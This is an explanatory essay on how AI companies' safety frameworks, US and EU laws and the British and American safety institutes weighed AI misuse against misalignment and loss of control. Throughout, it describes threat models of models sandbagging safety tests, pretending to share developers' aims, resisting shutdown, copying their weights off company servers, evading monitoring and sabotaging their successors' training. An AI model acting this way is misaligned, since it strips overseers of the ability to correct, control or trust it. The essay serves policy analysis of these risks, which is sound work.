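In a frontier safety framework, an AI company names the abilities that would make a model dangerous, promises to test for them, and lists the safeguards it will add if a model has them. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) explains the idea through one example, a model that can guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon.

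Anthropic published the first of these frameworks in September 2023. It defined catastrophic risk as "large-scale devastation" that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it (Anthropic, 2023). The scale it had in mind was thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses, though a footnote added that the worst catastrophes could be much larger. The framework named two sources of such risk. The first was misuse, such as helping someone build a weapon. The second was "autonomy and replication", in which a system spreads and acts against the intentions of its designers or users. This is a form of misalignment, though the framework did not call it that.

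Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the levels laboratories use for dangerous germs. A model would reach level 3 (ASL-3) if it substantially raised the risk of a deliberate catastrophe compared with search engines and textbooks. It would also reach ASL-3 if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks testing for early signs that it could copy itself and survive without help. Anthropic said its "first area of effort" would be biological weapons. It set that priority six weeks before Kamala Harris, speaking in London, called AI-designed bioweapons existential.

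OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, which defines catastrophic risk as anything that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or severely harm or kill "many individuals". It adds that this "includes, but is not limited to, existential risk". Researchers also treat existential risk as part of a wider category, but OpenAI's category starts at a much lower level of harm than theirs.

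OpenAI graded models from "low" to "critical" on cyberattacks, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It would release a model only if the risk was "medium" or lower after safeguards, and would stop developing one that stayed above "high". A model with critical autonomy could survive and copy itself with little instruction, secretly transfer itself off OpenAI's computers, or do AI research alone. OpenAI acknowledged that such a model would be very difficult to control. Yet it introduced even this category in terms of human misuse, saying that autonomy lets people misuse models on a large scale and evade attempts to stop it.

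OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced "many individuals" with the death or grave injury of thousands of people. It also tracks fewer dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI moved long unsupervised operation and self-copying to a list of "research categories", which it would study before deciding how they should affect releases. The list also includes "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately underperforms in a safety test, and the ability to undermine safeguards.

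OpenAI demoted misuse categories too, which makes the change harder to read as a move away from misalignment and towards misuse. It moved nuclear and radiological weapons to the research list and removed persuasion from the framework. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported the change as OpenAI no longer seeing mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit its criteria and that many of the problems needed solutions from society as a whole.

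To be tracked under the new criteria, a danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, newly possible because of AI, and "instantaneous or irremediable". The last criterion comes close to Bostrom's requirement of permanence, but a sudden disaster also qualifies, even if the world recovers. OpenAI's worst biological case is a new agent that could cause millions of deaths. Its worst case for self-improvement is progress so fast that people lose control of the system.

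The safeguards OpenAI requires differ by category. A model with high biological ability needs protection against misuse and theft, while one with a high ability to improve itself needs protection only against theft. Cyberattack is the only tracked category in which a high rating requires safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale use inside the company. OpenAI reasoned that a model able to hack and to work alone for long periods could disable the monitoring on which all the other protections depend. A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objected that it was "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" for both misuse and misalignment.

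Google DeepMind gave misalignment more room with each revision of its Frontier Safety Framework. The May 2024 version covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research (Google DeepMind, 2024). The February 2025 version addressed misuse and "deceptive alignment", in which a model only pretends to share its developers' aims (Google DeepMind, 2025). The September 2025 version expanded the plans for models that might interfere with operators' ability to direct, change or shut them down (Google DeepMind, 2025). Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) led with that danger, but Google's September version also added "harmful manipulation" as a form of misuse, five months after OpenAI had dropped persuasion as a category in its own framework.

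Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets its thresholds by what a model can do rather than how many people might die. For misuse, Google requires its release safeguards only before people outside the company can use the model. For a model that could greatly speed up AI research, Google also requires them before high-risk use inside the company. A misaligned model could do harm inside the company that made it, before any terrorist had the access needed to misuse it.

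Anthropic later dropped the figures from its definition of catastrophic risk. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes this risk as the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic wrote that it was using the term in its plain meaning and would handle legal definitions, such as California's, in separate documents.

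| Framework | Least harm stated | Misuse | Misalignment and related dangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks | Autonomy and replication |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | "Many" people severely harmed or killed, or hundreds of billions of dollars | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, persuasion | Model autonomy |
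| OpenAI, April 2025 | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks | Self-improvement; self-copying and evasion under research |
| Google, April 2026 | No figure in its thresholds | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation | Misalignment, machine-learning research |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | "Existential threats" or destabilised global systems | Chemical and biological weapons | Misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, automated research |

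### Which safeguards came first

Anthropic first used its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. *Activating ASL3 Protections* states that the company had not established that the model needed them. It applied them as a precaution because, as Anthropic later explained, better test results meant it could no longer rule out the danger.

The safeguards on use applied only to CBRN weapons. Separate AI models, trained on artificial examples of harmful and harmless requests, monitored conversations in real time and blocked a narrow class of weapons information. They were meant mainly to stop "universal jailbreaks", techniques that reliably get past a model's defences over a long series of questions. Anthropic did not aim to block single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula of the nerve agent sarin.

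Anthropic protected the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, with more than 100 security controls. Two people had to approve access to the weights, and a limit on outgoing data made a file that large slow to steal. The limit might also slow a model trying to copy itself elsewhere, but Anthropic described it as a defence against thieves.

OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025, treating its ChatGPT agent as having high biological capability, also as a precaution. At Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro set off an early warning for cyberattacks in 2025, which is a step below the critical level. The first alarm at all three companies was therefore about possible misuse by users.

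In February 2026, OpenAI gave GPT-5.3-Codex a "high" rating for cyberattacks. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of releasing the model without the misalignment safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also work alone for long periods, and that the requirement's wording had been ambiguous.

The order of these alarms is weaker evidence of priorities than it seems, because Anthropic would have had to apply ASL-3 if a model had passed its self-copying tests first. Biology came first partly because models approached that threshold faster. But the company chose where to set each threshold and which tests to build first.

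### The senators' framework

The narrowing was explicit in Washington, where Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed federal oversight of the most advanced future models on 16 April 2024. The *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (archived by AGORA, 2024) would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations if they were also general-purpose or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear work.

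Under the senators' proposal, companies that sold or rented large amounts of computing power would have to vet their customers and report big purchases. Developers would have to notify a government body before training a model and get a licence before releasing it. The licensing test "would only consider" safeguards against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. The senators did not specify a number of deaths or list loss of control, though they wanted the new body to report to Congress on unforeseen risks.

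The senators' public statements focused on misuse by enemies. Senator Jack Reed's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* lists foreign adversaries, terrorists and "less sophisticated bad actors". Romney said that AI carried enormous risks to national security and to "our humanity at large", which sounds like existential risk, but the remedy he described was to stop people from misusing AI.

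The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI)'s *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) praised the senators but asked them to add the danger of systems that people struggle to control, even when the users mean well. MIRI's chief executive had told a Senate forum that people would probably lose control of the future. The response recommended testing models for autonomy during training as well as before release. A check at release might come too late, since a model that can copy itself out of a laboratory could do so before anyone applies for a licence. In its full comments, MIRI (2024) wrote that there was a significant chance that such systems would pose "an existential risk to humanity".

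### Deaths and damages in law

Four months later California's legislature passed SB 1047, which had a wider list of causes. The bill defined a "critical harm" to include mass casualties from a CBRN weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also covered harm on that scale caused by a model acting with limited human oversight, if the same act by a person would be a serious crime. The bill did not specify how many deaths or injuries counted as "mass casualties". It did not use the phrase "loss of control" either, but it required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest models whether or not they were used in risky settings.

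A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. It defines "catastrophic risk" as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. SB 53 also requires developers to report certain cases in which a model deceives them to get around their controls, even if nobody has been hurt.

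New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a harm threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. That version covered CBRN weapons and crimes by models acting without meaningful human intervention, but did not name loss of control. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after legislators agreed to amendments that largely copied California's text, including its definition of catastrophic risk.

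The European Union's AI Act defines "systemic risk" by its effects on health, safety, security, rights or society as a whole, without setting a minimum number of deaths. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) quotes in full an explanatory passage from the Act. The passage mentions chain reactions that might affect "an entire city", intentional misuse, "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and models that copy themselves. Its wording is close to that of the Bletchley Declaration. In July 2025 the EU published a voluntary code of practice that developers can use to show that they comply with the Act. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) lists the four systemic risks named in the code: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks;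 harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

| Rule | Deaths or damage | Is loss of control listed? |
|---|---|---|
| Senators' framework, April 2024 | None | No |
| California's SB 1047, vetoed September 2024 | "Mass casualties", or $500 million | Not by name, but serious crimes by a loosely supervised model count |
| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion | Not by name, but serious crimes by an unsupervised model count |
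| EU code of practice, July 2025 | None in the definition of systemic risk | Yes |
| California's SB 53, September 2025 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion | Yes |

The legal thresholds are all far lower than the scholarly ones. The lowest threshold that scholars commonly use for a global catastrophe, 10 million deaths, is 200,000 times California's. Legislators had a practical reason to set low thresholds, since a state has to decide when a company must act and cannot wait for millions of people to die. But these laws do not distinguish a danger to 51 people from a danger to everyone. Loss of control entered American law as one cause of a mass-casualty event, not as a threat to the future of humanity.

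OpenAI now uses two definitions of serious risk. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to comply with Californian and European rules, starts at 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The company kept its Preparedness Framework for what it considers the most serious risks, which start at thousands of people and hundreds of billions of dollars. If those phrases mean at least 2,000 people and $200 billion, the compliance threshold is 40 times lower for deaths and 200 times lower for damage.

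The rules also made OpenAI address loss of control directly. OpenAI defined this as being unable to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. In the highest of its three tiers, a model outperforms top experts at most complex projects, works alone for long periods, and is stealthy enough that monitoring can't reliably show whether it is evading control. OpenAI called these tiers "exploratory", except where they concern self-improvement. It also applied that label to harmful manipulation, a danger that comes from misuse.

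### The British and American institutes

Britain's AI Safety Institute, which opened in November 2023, published test results for five language models in May 2024. The tests covered chemistry and biology, cyberattacks, the models' ability to work independently, and the strength of their safeguards. Simple jailbreaks worked on all five. The models could complete short tasks alone but failed at longer ones that needed planning. Only the tests of independent work had much to do with loss of control, and those were also relevant to misuse, because criminals could use an agent that can plan.

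In February 2025 the UK government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said it would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The new remit still covered misalignment, but it left out some of the everyday harms that Kamala Harris had wanted "safety" to include.

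Two months after the change of name, the institute published RepliBench, a set of tests for whether a model could copy itself without permission. The tests cover the steps this would require, such as buying computing power, passing identity checks and copying the model's weights to another machine. The best model scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks when it had ten attempts at each. It still did poorly at passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last. In July 2025 the institute and its partners launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI systems acting as their developers intend.

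In 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and its British counterpart tested an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. The tests covered biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and safeguards. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The department also told it to study foreign AI systems, and that September the center published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

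The word "demonstrable" seems to exclude loss of control, which nobody had demonstrated on a large scale. But American officials dropped the vocabulary of safety more completely than the subject. In July 2025 the same administration's AI Action Plan called for a research programme, with the centre as a partner, on how models work internally and how to control them.

Neither institute appears to publish how much it spends on misuse and how much on alignment or control. The British institute put its budget at about £66 million a year in 2025, while Congress gave the American one up to $10 million for 2024. Several governments, companies and charities paid into the Alignment Project, and its grants last longer than a year, so treating the fund as 23% of the British budget would be misleading. Still, the figures show that the British institute put substantial money into work on misalignment after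 it became a "security" institute.

### Counting effort by type of risk

The best available count covers company policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve companies' frameworks and lists the dangers each one includes.

| Danger | Policies that list it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Biological or chemical weapons | 11 |
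| Cyberattacks or malicious software | 11 |
| AI that automates AI research | 6 |
| Misalignment, loss of control, self-copying or advanced autonomy | 5 |

By December 2025, nearly all of the companies' policies listed misuse, but only those of Google DeepMind, Naver and xAI listed misalignment or loss of control by name. Magic listed self-copying, and Microsoft listed advanced autonomy. Meta, G42, Cohere and NVIDIA listed none of these dangers, nor automated research, as separate threats.

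A list of dangers does not show how hard a company works on each. Anthropic is missing from the last row, yet it employed many researchers on alignment. OpenAI promised in July 2023 to spend a fifth of its computing power on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, but it disbanded the team responsible in May 2024, after both leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power. This is evidence that OpenAI moved resources away from work on misalignment, but it does not show whether they went to misuse or to products.

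In philanthropy, by contrast, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy invited proposals in early 2025 for about $40 million of technical safety research, much of it on misalignment.

Research papers are harder to count by cause. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, collected 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. It sorted them by technique, but research on how a model works inside may help with both misuse and misalignment. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 86 academic works on large-scale AI risk and found 13 categories, including control, warfare and discrimination. They listed the categories alphabetically and did not count the works in each, so their review does not show where most of the effort goes.

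### Model behaviour in 2026

Anthropic's framework required extra work on misalignment once a model could automate enough AI research. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that threshold, but said that confidently ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective judgement than it would like. It therefore brought forward a public report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work, as it had brought forward safeguards against biological weapons in 2025 when it was uncertain about another threshold.

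Two weeks later Anthropic (2026) announced a complete rewrite of the policy. The version in force since July 2026 gives "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings" a separate entry. Anthropic is concerned about systems that people rely on heavily and that have access to sensitive assets. Such a system might carry out sabotage that leads to "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe". For example, it might secretly influence how its developers train its successors, or tamper with the evidence they use to judge safety.

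Anthropic counts sabotage as harmful from the moment it changes the odds of a later catastrophe, even if nobody dies at the time. Cotton-Barratt and Ord similarly placed an existential catastrophe at the moment expected value falls. Anthropic's rule is closer to the strict sense of existential risk than a rule based on counting deaths.

The practical commitments are still firmer for misuse than for misalignment. Anthropic promises to keep or improve its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. For misaligned systems, it promises to describe their abilities, their tendencies and its own monitoring in regular risk reports. It also recommends that every leading developer make a strong argument that its systems will not carry out sabotage. But it says it can't commit to following all its industry recommendations unless competitors do the same.

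Governments reacted more directly to incidents, and the 22 leaders and ministers cited them when they called for control of frontier AI in September 2026. Anthropic, by contrast, made its change in February because tests no longer produced clear results.

### Why misuse came first

Misuse is usually easier to test for than misalignment. Chin describes a CBRN attack as intentional, carried out by humans and linear, a sequence in which someone gets help from a model, releases a weapon, and people are hurt. Testers can give one group of novices a model and another group a search engine, then compare their results. To test for misalignment, they have to find out how a model would behave when it believes nobody is checking, which is difficult because a model that can recognise a test may behave well only during it.

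OpenAI's rules reflect this pressure. One of its five criteria for tracking a danger is that the danger can be measured, and OpenAI kept self-copying on the research list because its account of how self-copying would cause harm was not mature enough. But testability can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic had tests for self-copying in 2023, and Google added manipulation to its framework even though OpenAI considered manipulation too new to measure well.

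Misuse also fits the expertise of existing institutions. The senators wanted to staff their oversight body with AI scientists and officials who already handled biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear security. No comparable group had spent decades working on misaligned AI. The 2025 name changes also had political causes, because ministers in both countries wanted to promote the AI industry and distance themselves from arguments about bias and free speech.

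These pressures would have moved priorities towards misuse whatever anyone meant by "existential risk", and the dates fit that explanation better than one based on the phrase's wider meaning. Anthropic put biological weapons first in September 2023, two months after Dario Amodei had used "existential risk" in nearly its strict sense and reserved it for loss of control. He chose biology because he thought the danger was closer. The senators' framework does not use "existential", so a wider meaning of the word could have influenced it only indirectly.

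The wider use of the phrase may have influenced priorities indirectly. A senator who had heard officials call bioweapons existential might believe that a bill on bioweapons had dealt with existential risk. Romney's remark about "our humanity at large" is consistent with this, but he never explained why his framework left out loss of control. Drafts of the framework, letters between staff, or interviews with the people who wrote it could settle the question.

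Senator Richard Blumenthal's record gives the idea some support. He used "existential threat" to mean human extinction, and in September 2025 he and Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill under which the Energy Department would test advanced AI systems, including for loss of control. He used the phrase more strictly and considered a wider range of causes, but both could be explained by the hours he spent in 2023 questioning Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell about machines that resist being switched off.

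## Did the wider meaning help or distort the choice between misuse and misalignment?

The wider meaning probably did more to confuse the choice between misuse and misalignment than to improve it, though nobody has shown that it shifted much funding. Governments can get nearly all of its benefits, such as broader alliances and rules that officials can test, without calling a survivable disaster existential. The strict meaning also caused trouble when officials tied it to loss of control and then set loss of control aside as remote.

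### The case that it helped

The political argument for the wide sense is that a leader who calls nearer harms existential may bring more people behind the same rules. Governments regulate AI only when enough people want them to, and most people worry more about harms they can picture than about extinction.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that messages about existential risk have not produced sustained public pressure, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find exponential growth hard to grasp. Concern rises when the message is about lost jobs, damaged relationships or mental health, a finding they checked by testing messages on 1,063 people. Experts don't share a single fear. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts picked the three AI risks, out of 24, that most concerned them over five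 years. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with only 26.8%, ahead of the centralisation of power with 23.5%, so reaching a majority would mean combining several fears.

But this evidence supports talking about nearer harms, not calling them existential. If talk of extinction leaves people unmoved, describing job losses in the same terms could weaken a message that was working. The governments at Bletchley Park built their coalition without the word "existential". A coalition also helps with misalignment only if its members demand measures that address it, and a rule about deepfakes or hiring software may do nothing about a model that resists correction.

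Officials have a more practical reason to like the wide sense, which is that they can enforce only what somebody can check. Deaths can be counted, but nobody can measure the loss of humanity's potential. This is a sound reason to set a countable threshold, but such a threshold doesn't need the word "existential". California set its own at just over 50 deaths and serious injuries and used the term "catastrophic risk". Schmidt's "many, many, many, many people" is too vague to enforce, and the capability thresholds that ministers discussed in Seoul would work under either definition.

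Narrowing the term can also make it more precise. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, limited their survey of research to human extinction because it is fairly concrete and people readily agree that it matters. They thought discussing every possible global catastrophe from AI would involve too much speculation.

The strongest argument for the wide sense is that work against misuse also helps with misalignment, so it matters little which of the two fears the work is funded to address. *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk based on research at OpenAI, gives several examples. A company that watches for dangerous customers needs software to record and check conversations, and it can use much of the same software to watch the model. A method for finding "backdoors", hidden triggers that make a model suddenly change its behaviour, may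 also expose a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims, because such a model might change just as suddenly when it meets the right input. One AI might also jailbreak another with a hidden message, much as people jailbreak models now.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, partly agree. They point out that tests of persuasion and self-copying are relevant to both misuse and loss of control. But they argue that the remedies have to differ, because misuse comes from outside the system and loss of control from within it, and they want regulators to analyse the two separately. A filter for questions about nerve agents won't detect a model tampering with its own safety tests unless somebody builds it to. Critch and Krueger warn that a technique that works on present systems but fails on stronger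 ones could give a false sense of security. The overlap is a good reason to fund research on misuse, as long as somebody checks how much of it carries over to loss of control.

Work to prevent misalignment sometimes conflicts with work to prevent misuse. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) discusses a future AI that is better than people at virtually every mental task. Such an AI may try to take power if it is misaligned, since power is useful for almost any goal. Aligning it means making it do what its operators want, but they could then use it to take power themselves. Preventing misalignment can make this kind of misuse easier, because a would-be dictator needs an AI that reliably follows orders.

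Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think the trade-off between preventing misalignment and preventing misuse depends on circumstances and on the technique. They think some approaches to alignment would, in principle, not increase misuse, but argue that many current techniques plausibly do. They recommend good governance and "AI control", which means safety measures designed to work even if a system's goals are bad. An official who uses one label for both dangers could easily miss that a grant to reduce one might worsen the other.

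### The case that it distorted

A death toll doesn't measure whether the world can recover. If people compare disasters by their death tolls, and a speaker calls any disaster with a very large toll "existential", listeners have no reason to ask whether the damage is permanent. They will then undervalue work on the dangers most likely to cause permanent damage, which many researchers believe include misalignment.

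*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) used a version of Parfit's question about three outcomes to test how people compare extinction with a lesser catastrophe. In the British study, 753 people compared no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. A large majority ranked the outcomes in that order from best to worst. Those who did then said whether the step from the first to the second or from the second to the third was worse.

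| What participants read | Britons who thought the step from 80% to 100% was worse | Americans, in a repeat of the study |
|---|---|---|
| The three outcomes only | 23% | 19% |
| A reminder that survivors could have a long future | 50% | 39% |
| A promise that survivors' descendants would have an extremely good future | 77% | 67% |

Without a prompt, then, most people overlook permanence. They did so even though the question plainly distinguished 80% of people dying from everyone dying. A speaker who used "existential" strictly, without explaining why extinction is different, might not have changed their minds either. Some may not have overlooked anything, because a person who cares mainly about people alive today can reasonably think the first 80% of deaths is the larger loss. Using the word loosely removes one occasion for explaining permanence, which is a smaller fault than the argument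 suggests.

Another argument is that people react more strongly to intended harm, so if "existential risk" covers both a terrorist attack and a loss of control, officials choosing between them will tend to prioritise the attack. *The impact of legal expertise on moral decision-making biases* reports an experiment in which judges, attorneys and people without legal training rated the severity of harms from 1 to 9. All three groups rated intended harms as more severe than accidental ones, although the range of damage was the same. The judges and attorneys gave accidental harms lower scores than the other participants did, so professional experience had not removed the gap.

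*Scales of risk and adaptive 'dread'* applies a similar idea to public spending. Fear of terrorism can lead governments to overspend on prevention at the expense of education or health care, and American spending on homeland security rose dramatically after the 2001 attacks. But according to the same research, people also dread uncontrollable and unfamiliar hazards, and a runaway AI fits that description at least as well as a terrorist does. *The lasting effect of the Romantic view of nature* cites experiments in which people judged human-made hazards more harshly than natural ones with the same outcome. That gives no reason to expect them to judge misuse more harshly than misalignment, since people make misaligned AI too. None of these studies compared the two AI risks directly. Officials plausibly focus more on dangers that have a culprit, but they would do so whatever they called the dangers.

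The last step of the case is that spending on restricting access to a model may leave less for research on the model's goals, because money and skilled staff are limited. If officials have an attacker in mind, they will pay to keep attackers away from the model by vetting customers, blocking certain questions and guarding the weights. These measures don't change what a model tries to do when an honest customer gives it an ordinary task.

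This argument is right about what access controls can't do, but it assumes that the money would otherwise have gone to alignment. Neither the British nor the American testing institute appears to publish figures that could show this. Guarding a model's weights also helps somewhat against misalignment, since a thief could run a stolen model without its developer's monitoring.

The dictator scenario that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe is a more serious problem for the distortion argument. A few people with an obedient superhuman AI could take over the world, perhaps permanently and without many deaths, so a casualty count would miss this danger too. Aligning the AI with its operators wouldn't prevent the takeover, but limiting who can control it might. Some spending to prevent misuse therefore addresses existential risk in the strict sense, and a speaker who assumes that people always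 recover from misuse makes a mistake as serious as Schmidt's.

### When strict terms push misalignment aside

People who keep the terms apart can still neglect misalignment. The Lords committee put loss of control in its own category, called it remote and advised ministers mainly to monitor it. Others could easily repeat its reasoning that the evidence about biological attacks and cyberattacks is stronger, that officials should act first where the evidence is strongest, and that loss of control can therefore wait.

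According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), some experts consider loss of control implausible, some consider it likely, and others give it a modest likelihood but think its severity deserves attention. This disagreement makes it look reasonable for officials to wait, but experts may not agree for a long time.

To understand why the evidence for loss of control seems weak, Uuk and colleagues assessed 19 studies of eight properties that could make an AI system hard to control, including deception, self-preservation and self-copying. They asked whether each study measured the property it claimed to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its result would hold outside the laboratory. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible" overall, meaning that the evidence has serious gaps, not that the risk is improbable.

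None of the 19 studies did well on whether its results would hold in real use. Uuk and colleagues think responsible researchers may never be able to close that gap for the most dangerous properties, since the most direct test of whether a model can escape and survive on the open internet is to let it try. Loss of control may therefore look less well supported than an equally serious danger with simpler causes, so they advise regulators not to demand the same kind of proof for both. Taken too far, this advice would protect any frightening claim from evidence. They guard against this by asking for better tests and sustained attention, without short-term alarm. They assessed only models available up to mid-2025, so their work doesn't cover more recent cases like those 22 leaders and ministers cited in September 2026.

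Governments already allocate resources according to these judgements. Uuk and colleagues note that South Korea's AI safety institute includes loss of control in its remit, while the American centre focuses mainly on weapons and cybersecurity.

So strict vocabulary can help to postpone work on misalignment. The Lords' mistake, however, was to reserve the worst outcome for a single cause and then treat a small chance of it as negligible. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) avoids the first part of that mistake. It proposes using "existential risk" mainly for extinction, which AI might cause either through accidents and misuse or through systems with goals that go against human interests. Under that definition, an engineered virus is an existential risk if it could kill everyone, and a misaligned system can be a small problem or a fatal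 one. The wider meaning would not have led the Lords to give misalignment more weight, because a committee that ranks dangers by the strength of the evidence would rank loss of control low whether it shared a category with other dangers or had its own.

### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented and are not forecasts. Suppose that over some period misuse of AI has a 2% chance of killing 10 million people, and loss of control has a 0.1% chance of killing all 8 billion. The expected tolls are

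0.02 × 10,000,000 = 200,000 deaths and 0.001 × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000,000 deaths.

Suppose a government can afford only one of three programmes, which all cost the same. The first would halve the chance of the misuse disaster, saving 100,000 expected lives. The second would cut the chance of losing control by 1%, from 0.1% to 0.099%, saving 80,000. The third, a better version of the second, would cut that chance by 5%, to 0.095%, saving 400,000.

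| Programme | Expected lives saved | Fall in the chance of a mass-casualty event | Fall in the chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the misuse risk | 100,000 | About 1 percentage point | None, if the world always recovers |
| Cut loss of control by 1% of its value | 80,000 | About 0.001 points | 0.001 points |
| Cut loss of control by 5% of its value | 400,000 | About 0.005 points | 0.005 points |

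Measured by expected lives saved, the misuse programme beats the weaker control programme but loses to the stronger one. The programmes break even at a cut of 1.25%, since 1.25% of 8 million is 100,000. A government would need to know whether its money buys a cut of 1% or 5%, which it can't learn from any definition of "existential".

The ranking changes if the government wants to prevent as many mass-casualty events as possible, whatever their size. The misuse programme then ranks well ahead, because even completely removing the risk of losing control would lower the chance of such an event by only about 0.1 percentage points, a tenth of what the misuse programme achieves. Someone who takes "existential" to mean that many people die could use this measure without intending to, because it counts each disaster as one event.

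Giving weight to permanence can reverse the ranking. If the government treats the loss of all future generations as equivalent to 2 billion more deaths, extinction counts as 10 billion deaths, and the weaker programme on control saves the equivalent of 100,000 lives, the same as the misuse programme. Any greater weight puts the control programme ahead. With Bostrom's estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives, each counting as much as a present one, the same tiny cut in extinction risk would save 100 billion expected lives.

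That last result depends on the world always recovering from the misuse disaster. Let q be the chance that it never does, and suppose that failure to recover would lose the same 10¹⁶ lives. Halving the misuse risk has a 0.01 × q chance of preventing that loss, and the weaker programme on control has a 0.00001 chance. The two probabilities are equal when q is one in 1,000, or one in 200 for the stronger programme. Recovery from ten million deaths seems very likely, but a small chance of no recovery is enough to reverse the ranking. Beckstead made a similar point in 2015 about disasters with hundreds of millions of deaths.

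Showing people this arithmetic may not change their priorities. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 Americans how likely extinction would have to be this century to become society's highest priority. Some first answered the same question about the death of everyone in a city of a million, which lowered their median answer for extinction from 20% to 9.5% but made them no more willing to put extinction ahead of health care or education. In another experiment with 568 people, a 10-to-15-minute lesson on multiplying likelihood by harm didn't change priorities either. Participants were weighing extinction against everyday public services, so a specialist comparing two AI risks might respond differently. Still, the results make it doubtful that a better definition alone would redirect much money.

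### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Many critics object to any emphasis on extinction, however strictly the speaker defines it. *Big bang, low bar* quotes *Nature*'s editors, who wrote in 2023 that people should "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Bareis and colleagues make a similar complaint in academic terms, and want regulators to pay less attention to the worst imaginable outcome and more to how companies and institutions use AI now.

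In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, published on the website of AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that reports on automated decision-making, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that AI executives exaggerated future dangers so that current ones seemed small and only their companies seemed able to manage the technology. He considers this a new defence, different from that of cigarette makers, who agreed in 1953 to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research. He notes that Musk and other executives called for a pause on new language models in March 2023, while the EU was negotiating the AI Act, but that none of them paused. He adds that von der Leyen quoted the extinction warning that September, praised the companies' voluntary rules moments later and within months pushed to weaken much of the Act.

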